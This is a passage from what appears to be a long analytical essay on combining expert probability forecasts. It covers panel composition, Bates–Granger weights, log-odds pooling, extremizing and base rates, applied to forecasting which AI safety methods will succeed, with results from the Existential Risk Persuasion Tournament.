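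Broomell and Budescu's model explains why experts agree so much. The correlation between the clues they use has the most influence, ahead of differences in how they weigh those clues. If researchers and engineers read the same test report, their opinions will stay close even if their training leads them to stress different parts of it. An engineer who has seen the logs of a live system has a different clue, and is more likely to make different errors. Sharing those logs with everyone, as Satopää and colleagues would suggest, should make each forecast better. But the remaining errors would then come mostly from what nobody on the panel knew, and adding more forecasters of any type can't reduce those errors unless the new forecasters know something more.

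### Small panels and large panels

Adding more forecasters of one type improves accuracy only up to a limit, so the type that should be in the majority depends on the panel's size. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, studied panels of several types, assuming that members of each type are equally accurate and that the group's forecast is the plain average. They found that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group. In a large group, the majority should be the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with each other, even if those members are individually less accurate.

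The reason is a matter of counting. With $a$ researchers and $b$ engineers, the squared error of the plain average is

$$\frac{aV_R + a(a-1)C_R + bV_E + b(b-1)C_E + 2abD}{(a+b)^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of one person's error, $C$ the covariance between two people of the same type and $D$ the covariance between a researcher and an engineer. Three researchers contribute three variances and six covariances, but thirty contribute thirty variances and 870 covariances. In a large group individual accuracy hardly matters.

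Suppose researchers' forecast errors have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.7 with each other. Engineers' errors have a variance of 2 but a covariance of 0.4, perhaps because engineers work on different systems while researchers read the same papers. The covariance between a researcher's error and an engineer's is 0.2. These values are invented, since nobody has measured them for safety methods.

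| Panel size | Best split | Squared error, best split | All researchers | All engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 researchers, 1 engineer | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 3 of each | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 4 researchers, 8 engineers | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 12 researchers, 28 engineers | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Very large | 29% researchers, 71% engineers | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The weights from the Bates–Granger formula follow the same pattern. With one person of each type, the researcher gets 69% of the weight. With very many of each, the researchers' mean gets only 29%, because the engineers' larger individual errors average out and the researchers' shared errors do not. The two groups' means are equally accurate when each group has between four and five people.

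The exact split matters less than avoiding a very lopsided one. Six researchers and six engineers give 0.45, almost as good as the best panel of twelve. But ten researchers and two engineers give 0.60, worse than twelve engineers. A laboratory with many researchers and few engineers could easily assemble that panel, find that it did worse than engineers alone, and wrongly conclude that mixing doesn't help.

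The benefit also depends heavily on $D$, the covariance between researchers and engineers, which is the number an organiser is least likely to know. If $D$ were 0.4 instead of 0.2, making it equal to the covariance between two engineers, the best panel of twelve would have two researchers and a squared error of 0.524, compared with 0.533 for engineers alone. The gain from mixing would shrink from 17% to 2%. In very large groups, a second type helps only if its covariance with the best type is lower than the covariance between two forecasters of the best type.

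Adding superforecasters works the same way. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the best weights for any number of forecasts, which are proportional to the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied by a column of ones. When every pair of types has the same covariance $D$ and the groups are large, each type's weight is proportional to $1/(C-D)$. If superforecasters had a within-type covariance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.2 with both other types, the weights would be 19% for researchers, 48% for engineers and 32% for superforecasters. The squared error would fall from 0.34 to 0.30. Adding more types of this kind would bring the error closer to 0.2 but never below it, so the benefit of adding types is limited, as it is for adding people.

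Panels that choose their own members may never reach the best split. *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) extends the Lamberson–Page model to teams that add one member at a time and dislike disagreement as well as error. A team that gives any weight to both can get stuck before it reaches the most accurate mix. In the paper's main example, disagreement has a weight of only 2.5% and the pooling rule strongly favours the majority. Teams that start out fairly balanced move towards the best mix, though some stop partway. Teams that start with nearly all their members from one type add more of that type to reduce the minority's influence. This happens even though the model's teams know exactly how much accuracy each recruit would add, which real teams don't. The result comes from a model, with no data on real teams, but it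 is a reason for an organiser to fix the numbers of each type before inviting anyone.

### When members are biased

The results so far assume unbiased forecasters, which is a large assumption if researchers really do overrate new methods. In *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) allow for biased members and for errors that vary with the true value, as they would if people overrated weak methods and underrated strong ones. They find that in large groups diversity trades off linearly against accuracy, which fits their earlier result that adding a less skilled forecaster can improve a group more than adding a more skilled one.

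The formulas above account for bias if the average product of two people's errors replaces their covariance, which adds the product of their biases to each term. With very large groups and the invented numbers from before, if researchers overestimate by 0.5 and engineers underestimate by 0.5, the squared error is 0.65 for engineers alone and 0.36 for the best mix. Without the biases, mixing reduced the error only from 0.40 to 0.34. The biases also raise the researchers' weight in the best mix from 29% to 41%. But if both types overestimate by 0.5, the squared error of every mix rises by 0.25 and the researchers' weight stays at 29%.

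An organiser who knew these biases could subtract them without adding a second profession. Mixing the two professions is valuable when the organiser has reason to expect opposite biases but too little data to measure them.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The best weights depend on variances and correlations that must be estimated, and estimated weights have a poor record. Clemen's review describes two studies that combined forecasts from statistical methods, one by Newbold and Granger in 1974 and one by Winkler and Makridakis in 1983. Both found that weights based on estimated correlations performed badly. In a competition on 1,001 economic series, a plain average of several methods also did better than the only other way the organisers tried to combine them.

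Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the best weights can't do worse than equal ones. Elliott and Liao explain it by comparing two quantities. Estimating weights for $m$ forecasters from $T$ past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about

$$\frac{m-1}{T},$$

even in the best case, where the correlations never change. The other quantity is how much the true best weights would gain over equal ones. Unless that gain is larger, estimating the weights does harm.

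The best weights usually improve only slightly on a plain average. Elliott and Liao drew many random sets of correlations for four to eight equally accurate forecasters, with no negative correlations or negative best weights. In the great majority of cases, the gain was less than 5%. With seven forecasters, the loss from estimating the weights is 6% with 100 past outcomes, which is larger than nearly all of the possible gains, and 3% with 200, which is still larger than about 90% of them.

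They also tested this on real economists, using all 6,648 groups of three who had forecast US growth in more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights always do at least as well as the plain average on the data used to fit them, because the fitting guarantees it. On new data, the plain average did better in about half of the groups. The groups share members, so this is far less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be, but it suggests that estimating weights from 40 quarters of records gave little advantage.

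A laboratory will have much less data. If the true correlation between researchers' and engineers' errors is 0.5 and 25 questions have settled, the estimated correlation could easily fall anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.75. With the standard deviations from the first table, an estimate of 0.13 would give the engineers a weight of 28%, and an estimate of 0.75 would give them −13%. The correct weight is 14%. Estimating a separate weight for each of twelve people from 30 questions would increase squared error by at least 37%.

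Estimating one weight per type takes much less data, because with two types there is only one number to estimate. But in the panel of six researchers and six engineers, the best weights would reduce the squared error by only 0.4% compared with equal weights. The organiser would need about 265 settled questions before the estimated weights could be expected to do better than equal ones. Elliott and Liao show that equal weights are optimal when each forecaster's variance and covariances with the others add up to the same total. In this panel the totals are close, at 5.7 for a researcher and 5.2 for an engineer, because the engineers' larger individual errors roughly offset the researchers' larger shared ones.

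When outcomes are hard to predict, the gains are even smaller relative to the total error. *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) shows that a large error common to all forecasters leaves the best weights unchanged but makes them matter less. This effect is strong for yes/no questions. In a hypothetical example, each method has a true 50% chance of passing a test. The researchers' probabilities scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the engineers' with one of 30, and the error correlation is 0.2. The Brier score is then 0.290 for the researchers alone, 0.289 for the plain average, and 0.283 for the best weights. The uncertainty of the outcomes accounts for 0.25 of each score.

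Equal weights can still perform badly. Elliott and Liao show that, under the same restrictions, the worst case for a plain average is a panel in which a few people make unrelated errors and the rest are near-copies of each other. It is then best to drop the near-copies and average the others. In a simulation with eight forecasters and 100 past outcomes, where the best policy was to keep two, the plain average had a squared error of 1.74. Using the group whose average forecast had been most accurate in the past gave 1.53, close to the ideal 1.50. When the best policy was to keep seven of the eight, the plain average had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.21. Even without past outcomes, an organiser can avoid most of the danger by not inviting people who are likely to make the same errors, such as five engineers from one team.

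The economists' record is also less relevant to a mixed panel than it seems. Diebold and colleagues examined ten people who forecast growth throughout the 2010s. All but two of the 55 variances and covariances of their errors were within 10% of the median. Equal weights are close to ideal for a group that uniform, but the case for mixing professions depends on the groups being different.

A compromise is to estimate a few quantities and assume the rest. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes weights that depend on each person's past accuracy and on one correlation common to every pair. These weights did better than other ways of combining forecasts on macroeconomic and experimental data with short track records. But using one correlation for every pair ignores the difference between pairs from the same profession and pairs from different professions,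 which is the reason to use a mixed panel. An organiser could keep that difference by averaging the forecasts within each profession and then applying the heuristic to those averages.

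## Turning several probabilities into one

An organiser who has decided how much weight each profession gets must still choose how to combine the forecasts. The common ways of averaging probabilities for yes/no questions can give quite different results. If researchers and engineers have separate reasons to think a method will work, someone who knew all of those reasons would be more confident than any of them, so the best pooled forecast may be higher than any average.

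### Mean, median and mean log odds

Suppose an organiser asks five people whether a method will still work 30 days after release, and they answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. A third rule uses the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The organiser takes the logarithm of each person's odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back into a probability:

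$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

For these five people it gives 20%, the same as the median. The rules differ more when someone is nearly certain.

| Pooling rule | Forecasts of 5, 10, 20, 30, 60% | Forecasts of 0.1, 10, 20, 30, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 24% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Mean of log odds | 20% | 10% |

Lowering one forecast from 5% to 0.1% barely moves the mean, but it cuts that person's odds from 1:19 to 1:999, which halves the pooled forecast under the third rule. This makes the pooled forecast better if the person is an engineer who has seen the method break, and worse if the person is careless. A single forecast of 0% would pull the pooled forecast to 0% whatever the others believed. People usually avoid this by replacing 0% and 100% with values such as 1% and 99%, but Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in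 *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, know of no principled way to choose the replacement. They instead average the probabilities first and take the log odds of the mean.

The choice of rule can change which methods a laboratory tests. If all five people gave a second method 22%, the mean would rank the first method higher, but the other two rules would rank the second higher.

The averaging has to use the logarithms of the odds, because averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives inconsistent answers. A comment under *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post on pooling rules, gives an example where Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 99%. Averaging the logarithms of those probabilities gives an 89% chance of rain, and doing the same for no rain gives 4.5%, so the two don't add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 95.2% and 4.8%.

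### Two reasons to extremize

Extremizing the pooled forecast means multiplying its log odds by a factor $d$:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = d \cdot L.$$

With $d=1$ nothing changes, and with $d=2$ a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%. A value below 1 moves the forecast back towards 50%.

One of the two reasons Baron and colleagues give for using a $d$ above 1 is that noise pushes forecasts near 0 and 1 inward. This should affect the mean but not the median, since half of the errors still fall on each side. They were therefore puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median too.

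They attribute this to each person knowing only part of the evidence and sensibly holding back as a result. In the earlier example of two coin flips that must both land heads, suppose one person sees the first flip and another sees the second. If both flips are heads, each person will correctly say 50%, but anyone who knew what both had seen would say 100%. Neither person has made a mistake, so better training in probability would not remove the need to extremize.

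Baron and colleagues simulated this caution by shrinking everyone's log odds by a factor $c$, and the best $d$ for the median was exactly $1/c$. They then looked for the best values of $d$ on 80 yes/no questions about international events from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For each question, they split forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasters and pooling rule | Best $d$ | Brier score with $d=1$ | Brier score with best $d$ |
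|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Experts needed less extremizing, as the theory predicts for people who believe they are missing less information. In the table, the experts' mean beats the others' by 0.009 before extremizing and loses by 0.009 after it. The winner in a trial of mixed and single-type panels could likewise depend on $d$. Applying one fixed $d$ to every panel doesn't solve this, because it may suit one panel better than another. It is fairer to choose $d$ separately for each panel, using the same procedure on an earlier batch of questions.

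Baron and colleagues chose each $d$ on the same questions they scored, so the last column overstates the benefit of extremizing. The best values of $d$ varied little when one question at a time was left out (standard deviation 0.03 to 0.09), but the standard error calculated from that variation by the jackknife method is about nine times larger with this many questions. The experts' 2.43 is therefore uncertain by roughly 0.5 either way.

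The best-known method for fitting $d$ comes from Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. It averages log odds and multiplies the result by $d$, as in the formula above. In their test on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, it did better than several widely used rules. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, these included the mean and the median, even though the real forecasts did not follow the distribution that the model assumes. The same post gives the range for the best $d$ as 1.161 to 3.921. That range is too wide to provide a standard value, since a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% at the bottom and 97% at the top.

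### How much evidence the forecasters share

If people make cautious forecasts because they lack evidence, the right $d$ should depend on whether their colleagues have that evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) formalizes this in what is usually called the partial-information model. It starts from the same hidden total of evidence as the bias-information-noise model but leaves out bias and noise. Each person sees a fraction $\delta$ of the total, and any two people have a fraction $\rho$ of the total in common. Someone whose evidence adds up to $X$ states the probability $\Phi(X/\sqrt{1-\delta})$.

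For two people who each hold the same amount of evidence, the best forecast that anyone could make from their two answers works out as

$$\hat p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\dfrac{\delta}{\delta+\rho}\,(X_1+X_2)}{\sqrt{1-\dfrac{2\delta^2}{\delta+\rho}}}\right).$$

Suppose each holds 30% of the evidence and both say 70%.

| Evidence in common | Best pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| All of it | 70% |
| Half of it | 77% |
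| None of it | 92% |

Suppose two forecasters each give a method a 70% chance of working. If they have read the same things, the second forecast adds nothing and the combined forecast should be 70%. If they have read entirely different things, 70% is far too low, and averaging can't correct it because any average of 70% and 70% is 70%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove two more general results. First, the most likely amount of extremizing needed grows with the diversity of the group's evidence and with the total amount of evidence the group holds. Second, extremizing the group's average is more likely to help than to harm, unless everyone gives the same forecast. They average on the normal-curve scale, which behaves much like log odds. Both results assume calibrated forecasters. Satopää and his coauthors acknowledge that real experts are often poorly calibrated, and a group of overconfident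 people may need no extremizing.

This model gives a formal reason to extremize a mixed panel's forecast more than that of a panel from one profession. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives weights for groups of any size. When $k$ people are equally informed, every pair's evidence has correlation $\rho$ and each person's evidence is fairly weak, their weights amount to a $d$ of roughly $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. This is the earlier formula for how many independent people a correlated group is worth, with correlated evidence in place of correlated errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.8 between the evidence of two researchers or two engineers, and 0.3 between that of a researcher and an engineer. Twelve researchers would then have a $d$ of about 1.2, and six of each would have about 1.8. With 50% as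 the starting point, a pooled forecast of 70% would become 73% for the twelve researchers and 82% for the mixed panel.

An organiser who has everyone read the same material before forecasting will need a smaller $d$. Lichtendahl and colleagues mention Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams that share information well, such as teams of superforecasters. Sharing evidence first therefore helps an organiser who has no good way of estimating $d$, because a panel that has pooled its evidence needs a value close to 1.

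### Away from 50% or away from the base rate

So far "more extreme" has meant further from 50%. That makes sense only if people would have said 50% before seeing any evidence, which is too optimistic for most safety methods. Suppose 20% of comparable methods have worked, and researchers and engineers each give a new one 40%. Both groups have seen evidence that doubled their estimate.

If they saw the same thing, the answer is 40%. If their evidence is independent, meaning that once the outcome is known one group's evidence reveals nothing about the other's, Bayes' rule lets an organiser multiply the odds. The base rate is odds of 1/4 and a forecast of 40% is odds of 2/3, so each group's evidence multiplied the odds by 8/3. Applying both gives

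$$\frac14 \times \frac83 \times \frac83 = \frac{16}{9},$$

which is a probability of 64%. Extremizing away from 50% with $d=2$ squares the odds of 2/3 instead, which gives 4/9, or 31%. Two pieces of good news have made the method look less promising than either group thought it was.

The repair is to measure log odds from the base rate $b$:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + d\left(L - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right).$$

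With $b$ at 20%, a $d$ of 1 gives 40% and a $d$ of 2 gives 64%. Values of $d$ between 1 and 2 describe evidence that partly overlaps. But the result now depends heavily on $b$. Here is how two independent forecasts of 40% combine under different base rates.

| Base rate | Pooled forecast with $d=2$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 31% |

Nobody has a long record of which safety methods worked, so an organiser might be unsure whether the base rate is 10% or 30%, and that choice alone changes the combined forecast by 29 percentage points. The formula also assumes that all forecasters started from the same base rate, which may be false for a mixed panel. Researchers who think of methods that reached publication may start from 40%, and engineers who think of methods that reached users may start from 10%. A forecast of 40% would then be no evidence either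 way from a researcher but strong evidence from an engineer that the method works. Giving all forecasters the same base rate in their briefing would make this assumption closer to true.

Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing as moving the average forecast further from the base rate. In their example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

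Even for people with entirely separate evidence, the full $d=2$ may be too high. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

Two experts each watch a different flip of the same coin, both see heads, and each puts the chance of heads on tomorrow's flip at 2/3. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses this example to show that the pooled forecast should be higher than 2/3. Multiplying the odds gives 80%, but the correct answer is 75%, because both flips are evidence about the coin, and even a coin that favours heads can land tails. Similarly, a researcher's test and an engineer's test of a safety method are both evidence about the method's quality, and a good method can still fail after release.

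When forecasters have some evidence in common, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than their average. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this antiextremizing and give an example about loans. Two experts estimate the probability that a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each then sees the outcomes of two earlier loans. The first expert saw two defaults and says 75%, and the second saw one default and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the best forecast is 67%. But if they had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. In that case two of only three loans defaulted, and the best forecast is 60%.

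The 2017 data came from three machine-learning models that predicted defaults on about a million home loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars. The fitted combination was more extreme than the average in about 80% of cases and less extreme in the rest. In the 2022 journal version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the combination was less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others were below it.

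Whenever the professions on a mixed panel really disagree, their forecasts will fall on opposite sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the researchers say 40% and the engineers say 10%. If their evidence is independent, multiplying the odds gives the right answer, 23%, which is closer to the base rate than the 25% mean of the two forecasts. A mixed panel therefore justifies more confidence than a single profession when its members agree, but little or no extra confidence when they are on opposite sides of the base rate.

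### Choosing *d* without a track record

Fitting $d$ requires questions whose answers are already known, and a laboratory will have few. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a value that is safe when the organiser knows the base rate but not how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They score a pooling rule by how much of the possible improvement over the base rate it achieves, where 100% means doing as well as someone who knew everything the forecasters knew. They then find the rule with the highest worst-case score.

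With two forecasters, trusting one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71% and extremizing the average guarantees 76%. With seven, the figures are 14%, 25% and 31%. The factor that achieves this for $n$ forecasters is

$$d = \frac{n\left(\sqrt{3n^2-3n+1}-2\right)}{n^2-n-1},$$

which is 1.29 for two people and 1.64 for twelve, and approaches $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, for large groups. In the example with a 20% base rate and two forecasts of 40%, it gives 47%. No fixed factor can do very well in every case. Neyman and Roughgarden show this with two extreme situations, one in which all the forecasters have the same evidence and one in which their evidence is independent. For twelve people, no single $d$ can guarantee more than 28% in both.

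The guarantee depends on a condition called projective substitutes: roughly, that each extra person's evidence adds less the more evidence the organiser already has. This condition can fail exactly where a mixed panel should be most useful. Suppose a method works only if the data format in training matches the one in the live system, and there are two equally common formats. The researcher knows the first and the engineer knows the second. Each forecasts 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those two numbers, though the two people could work it out by talking for a minute.

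Neyman and Roughgarden proved their result for estimates of quantities. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) applied the factor to log odds, which the proof doesn't cover, and tested it on 899 settled yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All of the rules below give recent forecasts more weight.

| Pooling rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 |
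| Median | 0.121 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 |
| Log odds, $d=1.55$ fitted to these questions | 0.111 |
| Log odds, Neyman–Roughgarden factor, away from 50% | 0.111 |
| Log odds, Neyman–Roughgarden factor, away from 36% | 0.106 |

The fifth row is the most impressive, because a factor from theory did as well as one that Sevilla fitted to the answers. The last row uses the share of these questions that came out "yes", and Sevilla points out that nobody could have known this exactly in advance. The result still suggests that the choice of reference point matters about as much as the decision to extremize.

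The main objection to borrowing any of these values is that they come from other subjects. The logit model's range is for geopolitics, and Metaculus draws a large and varied crowd. A dozen people who work on AI safety may have read the same papers, in which case their combined forecast needs less extremizing, or they may be overconfident, in which case it needs none. Baron and colleagues later found some cases where the best $d$ was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data, but with 25 settled questions the standard error on $d$ would be close to 1, nearly twice as large as in the Good Judgment figures.

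An organiser who extremizes a 70% forecast to 89% with $d=2.5$ worsens the expected Brier score by 0.037 if 70% was right. Leaving the forecast at 70% worsens the score by the same amount if 89% was right. Either loss is several times larger than the 0.007 improvement from using the best weights instead of a single profession in the earlier example with two groups.

Most of this doesn't matter to a laboratory that only wants to pick two methods out of ten, because using the same $d$ and base rate for all ten will stretch or shrink the pooled forecasts without changing their order. The order can change only if the organiser varies $d$ or the base rate between methods, for example because everyone has read the same report about one method and nobody has read a report about another.

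Alex Mennen, a reader of Sevilla's post, proposed using a second group of forecasters to get a base rate for each question. Generalists with practice in calibration would answer without doing much research, and the organiser would extremize the specialists' forecasts away from the generalists'. In a mixed panel, the superforecasters' forecasts would then be the starting point instead of being pooled with the rest. The idea is untested, and it would go wrong if the generalists had already absorbed what the specialists know.

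### Asking people what the others will say

An organiser can also try to measure directly how much evidence forecasters share, by asking each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of the others' forecasts. Palley and Soll have proposed methods of this kind, as have Peker and Wilkening.

Suppose everyone on a large panel has read the same test report, showing that a method cut harmful answers by 20 points. Each person also has a private clue as reliable as the report, and the clues average 12 points. People weigh the two equally, so the mean forecast is 16. Averaging cancels most of the errors in the private clues, but it doesn't reduce the report's error, which is in every forecast. The best estimate is therefore close to 12.

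The organiser sees only the forecasts, and can't tell from a mean of 16 that anything is wrong. But each panel member expects the others to have read the report too, and their best guess about the others' private clues is their own forecast. They will therefore predict that the others' average lies halfway between the report and their own forecast, which makes the mean prediction 18. The actual mean is lower than the panel expected, which means the private clues point lower than the report, so the organiser should go below 16.

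If $\bar x$ is the mean forecast, $\bar z$ the mean prediction of others' forecasts and $w$ the weight people give to their private clues, the estimate is

$$\bar x + \frac{\bar x - \bar z}{w} = 16 + \frac{16-18}{0.5} = 12.$$

The organiser can also estimate $w$, because in this set-up a person whose forecast is 1 point higher will predict an average $w$ points higher. This method amounts to extremizing away from the information everybody shares, and it doesn't require questions whose outcomes are already known.

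The same reasoning works for questions with fixed answers, where researchers call it the "surprisingly popular" rule. Powell and colleagues give the example of naming the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say Philadelphia and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule picks it even though most people chose Philadelphia. Powell and colleagues cite three studies, by Prelec, Martinie, Palley and others, in which giving more weight to such a minority worked on general-knowledge questions. Some people already know the answers to those questions, but nobody knows yet whether an untried safety method will work, so a minority that expects to be outvoted might have better evidence or might just be contrarian.

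Powell and colleagues look for informed minorities without asking the extra question. They use the skew of the forecasts, since a small group far from the rest gives the distribution a long tail on one side. Their formula adds a term for this skew to the log odds of the mean, and fitting it to past questions determines whether the term moves the result towards the minority or away from it. They report better predictions than competing rules on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. In the earlier case of five researchers at 80% and one engineer at 10%, the forecasts would skew down, towards the engineer. But the organiser of a mixed panel already knows who the engineer is, and the formula's three fitted values would be hard to estimate from a few dozen settled questions.

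On a mixed panel, the organiser could make the extra question more specific by asking each forecaster to predict two averages, one for the rest of their own profession and one for the other profession. If the researchers predict the engineers' forecasts accurately, the two professions probably share most of their evidence, and the pooled forecast needs little extremizing. If they are far off, either the engineers know something different or the researchers don't understand how engineers think, and a conversation between the two groups would be the easiest way to find out which.

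## Forecasting tournaments with experts and skilled generalists

Conversation doesn't always bring two groups of forecasters closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of the threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people first forecast alone, then debated online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate, after which everyone forecast again.

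The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) found that four months of discussion barely changed the forecasts of either the specialists or the generalists. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. If one group had only lacked facts, the other should have been able to supply them in that time. It seems more likely that the groups started from different base rates or weighed the same arguments differently, and no outcomes were yet available to correct either group. An engineer can more easily persuade a researcher that a test environment lacks a tool, because the researcher can check.

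### Accuracy on 38 settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

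The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. But any large panel's median would beat a typical individual. The summary doesn't compare the overall median with that of the superforecasters alone or the experts alone, so it doesn't show whether mixing the groups helped.

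The tournament's data would suit that comparison well because its groups were large. If the errors within a group had a correlation of 0.5, 85 people would be equivalent to 1.98 independent forecasters, and 169 people to 1.99. A mixed panel would gain almost nothing from its size alone, so if it clearly beat both groups' medians, the mix would have to be the reason. But with only 38 questions, a small win could easily be luck.

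The participants were also compared with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all participants may have beaten the no-change algorithm, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend algorithm. The Institute explains that both algorithms do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions were about. A trial of panels on safety methods needs similar baselines, such as a rule that every method will do as well in production as in its latest test. A panel that can't beat such a rule isn't worth its members' time, even if it does better than other panels.

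### Which group was closer depended on the subject

The Institute's summary gives both groups' forecasts for six outcomes. For the four about AI, it gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, so a perfect forecast would have been 100%. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, MMLU of exam questions across many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The last column is the unweighted average of the two groups' forecasts.

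| Outcome | Perfect forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 100% | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU | 100% | 25% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 100% | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 100% | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 |
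| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The experts were closer on all four AI outcomes, giving them an average probability of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%. The superforecasters were closer on both climate outcomes. They expected less progress than the experts in every case, which made them less accurate on AI, where progress was faster than either group expected, and more accurate on climate technology, where it was slower.

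In every row, both groups' forecasts were too high or both were too low, so there was no bracketing and the average was more accurate than one group's forecast and less accurate than the other's. An organiser who trusted only the experts after seeing the AI results would have had the worse forecast of hydrogen costs.

Averaging the forecasts of researchers and engineers can help even when both groups miss on the same side of the true value. The average's absolute error on such a question is the mean of the two groups' errors, so over any number of these questions it can never beat the better group. It can do so under squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. Suppose researchers overestimate one method's effect by 1 point and another's by 3, while engineers overestimate the first by 3 and the second by 1. Each group has a mean squared error of 5. The average forecast is 2 points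 too high both times, so its mean squared error is 4, lower than either group's.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts works only if the groups are about equally accurate overall and each is closer on some of the questions. On the four AI outcomes, the experts were closer every time. With the outcomes scored as yes/no questions, the Brier scores were 0.58 for the experts, 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.69 for the average of the two. On these questions, all about one subject, averaging in the superforecasters made the forecast worse than the experts' alone.

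The six outcomes are also a poor sample of the 38. The Institute chose them because they were surprising, and both groups are likely to have missed in the same direction on questions that surprised everybody. The truth may have fallen between the two groups' forecasts more often on the other 32.

It isn't obvious whether safety methods are more like hydrogen or the AI benchmarks. A method that does well in small tests but gives no significant improvement in production training, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong method did, looks like hydrogen. The agents that closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking look more like the AI benchmarks. If the cautious group and the hopeful group can each be right about different methods, a mixed panel is safer, but nobody has measured how often each group is right.

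### What a track record is worth

The sponsor of the Good Judgment Project's tournament posed 100 to 150 questions a year on world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a given date. According to Satopää and colleagues, the tournament paid each participant $150 regardless of accuracy, and leader boards listed the best forecasters. The questions resolved within months, so each person soon had a long record.

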